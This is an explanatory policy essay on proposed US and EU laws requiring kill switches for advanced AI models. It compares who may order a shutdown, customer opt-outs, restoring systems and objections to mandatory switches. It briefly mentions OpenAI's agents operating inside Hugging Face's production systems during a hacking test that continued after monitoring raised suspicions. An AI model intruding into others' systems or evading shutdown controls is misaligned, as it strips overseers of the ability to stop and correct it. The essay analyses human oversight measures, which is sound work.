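Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let developers, rather than the government, decide when to use it. Companies understand their own systems better than a government department does, and they can act without waiting for an official finding. But they lose money when they switch off a product, and they may not act on a warning. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the company's monitoring raised suspicions.

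A third bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers frontier models (the most advanced AI models), including their deployment. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could act before anything had gone wrong, but it would have to rely on a prediction.

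The table compares who could stop a system under each text.

| Text | Who may order a stop | Whether one person could do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The company or the secretary of homeland security | The secretary could, after consulting two other officials |
| AI Emergency Button Act (bill) | The company | Depends on the company's own rules |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The commerce secretary | Apparently, from WLRN's description |
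| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The company, or a court if California's attorney general sued | Depends on the company's rules, or on the judge |
| EU AI Act | Whoever oversees the system; national authorities can order a withdrawal or recall | The overseer could; for authorities, it depends on national procedure |
| Directive 3000.09 | A trained operator | Yes, where the weapon's procedures give one operator the control |

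The weapons directive requires several senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, but it leaves deactivation to the operator. Making a system harder to start than to stop also suits the hospital's approvers, because mistakenly suspending drug orders does little damage. Mistakenly stopping a weapon while it is intercepting incoming missiles is more serious.

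None of the three federal bills made quick progress. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected and proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy considered his bill imperfect but necessary.

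Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported the day before that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to move. The House was about to leave until after the November elections. The US House of Representatives' official record lists the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced, under the number H.R. 9917. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

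### Whether a customer may opt out

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the supplier or the customer's head of IT gets to shut down the AI when it is part of a company's software. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't settle this. It places its duties on large developers, so the hospital group wouldn't have to build a switch, but it also gives the group no right to refuse one.

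This matters most when the model runs on the hospital's own servers. If the developer also sells the model through its own service, it could have duties under the bill, which requires the ability to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". The wording doesn't limit the duty to copies on the developer's machines, so the developer could need a way to stop the hospital's copy remotely, the kind of power the Pentagon feared Anthropic had over Claude. The bill could also be read more narrowly, as requiring the developer to control only its own service. When revising the definitions, the secretary has to consider how a developer makes its weights available, and could then exempt copies that customers hold.

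A better rule for those copies would put the duty on whoever runs the machines. The hospital would have to show that it could stop and restore its own servers, and the developer would need no access to them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, gives users the clearest opt-out from automatic security updates. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027. Where automatic security updates are suitable, manufacturers must turn them on by default, give users a clear and easy way to opt out, and let them postpone an update. According to the Act's preamble, users of professional networks and industrial equipment may not expect automatic updates, because an update could interfere with their work.

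For a household robot, automatic updates that the owner can turn off are a sensible compromise. Most owners will leave them on and get security fixes without doing anything, while an owner who distrusts the manufacturer can refuse them. But an intruder who takes over the owner's account can also turn off updates and keep the robot on a version with a known flaw. The manufacturer could make this harder by requiring a button press on the robot and texting the owner about the change.

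A customer who opts out of updates may not be able to opt out of shutdown. If the customer's robot depends on a model at the manufacturer's data centre, the manufacturer can still stop the robot by refusing its requests.

### Getting the system back

A company could obey an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act without regaining control of its systems. It could cut the power to its servers, confirm this to the secretary and pass an inspection, while an intruder still had spare accounts to use when the servers restarted.

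The bill includes some useful parts of a recovery process. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the record of how it ran, so investigators would have evidence. It would also have to notify users where practicable. With advance notice, a hospital could switch to paper ordering before its agents were shut down, but the bill doesn't require the notice to come before the shutdown.

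It sets no conditions for restarting the system. A law could require the company to fix the vulnerability that let the intruder in, replace stolen credentials and check the model against a known-good state. It could also name the person who decides whether the company has done enough. Without such rules, the company and the government have to negotiate the conditions during the emergency. Anthropic's customers waited more than 18 days for Fable 5 to return, mostly because of a dispute over safeguards.

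Article 15 of the EU's AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a high-risk system robust, but it doesn't require them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires most connected products to have a simple form of recovery, a way to reset to their original state. The original software may have known flaws, so recovery also depends on the manufacturer's duty to supply security updates.

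### Objections to mandatory kill switches

Shutting down a widely used model would disrupt everyone who depends on it. Paul opposed Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold would exempt most makers of such software, but a shutdown could still affect them because their products might run on a large developer's model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes businesses' concern about how an ordered shutdown would affect their operations.

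Supporters can reply that the order must be proportionate and that the secretary has to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. The bill also mentions moving services to a backup, but customers would have to test that backup beforehand, since one chosen when the order is issued may not work.

A mandatory switch could also attract attackers. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would give the Department of Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers and no universal button. Someone who hacked the department could send false orders but couldn't turn off a model directly. Developers can already shut down the models they host, so for those models the law would give attackers little new to steal. The objection is much stronger for models on customers' machines, because the law might force developers to build remote access that doesn't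 exist today.

Critics also fear political misuse, because the administration in office would decide when to use the power. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who expects the power to be "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. This fear is reasonable, because a federal court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism.

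The bill's safeguards are a report to Congress and court review, but both come after the shutdown, and the report has no deadline. Requiring the commerce secretary's consent would help only a little, because the same president appoints both secretaries. Requiring a judge's approval within three days would be a stronger check, and it would not slow the first response, because the order could take effect immediately and lapse if the judge refused.

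Thierer also doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough. There is some support for this in the bill, which would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for only about three days. The company therefore has to respond to an attack first, using its own switch, and a government order is more useful when a company refuses to act.

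No American order can reach every copy of every model. Jason Rebholz, head of the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't attempt to create one. It could work well for a closed model that runs only on its developer's service, but it would do nothing about stolen weights or copies of an open model on other people's computers. Rebholz advises organisations to control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's, which they would need to do with or without the law.

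Finally, Thierer objects that companies may do only the minimum the law requires, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". A minimum is still an improvement for a company that has never tested its ability to stop a model. But the bill provides for audits only after an emergency order and requires no drills beforehand, so a company could have a switch that satisfies the rules and discover only during an emergency that it doesn't work.
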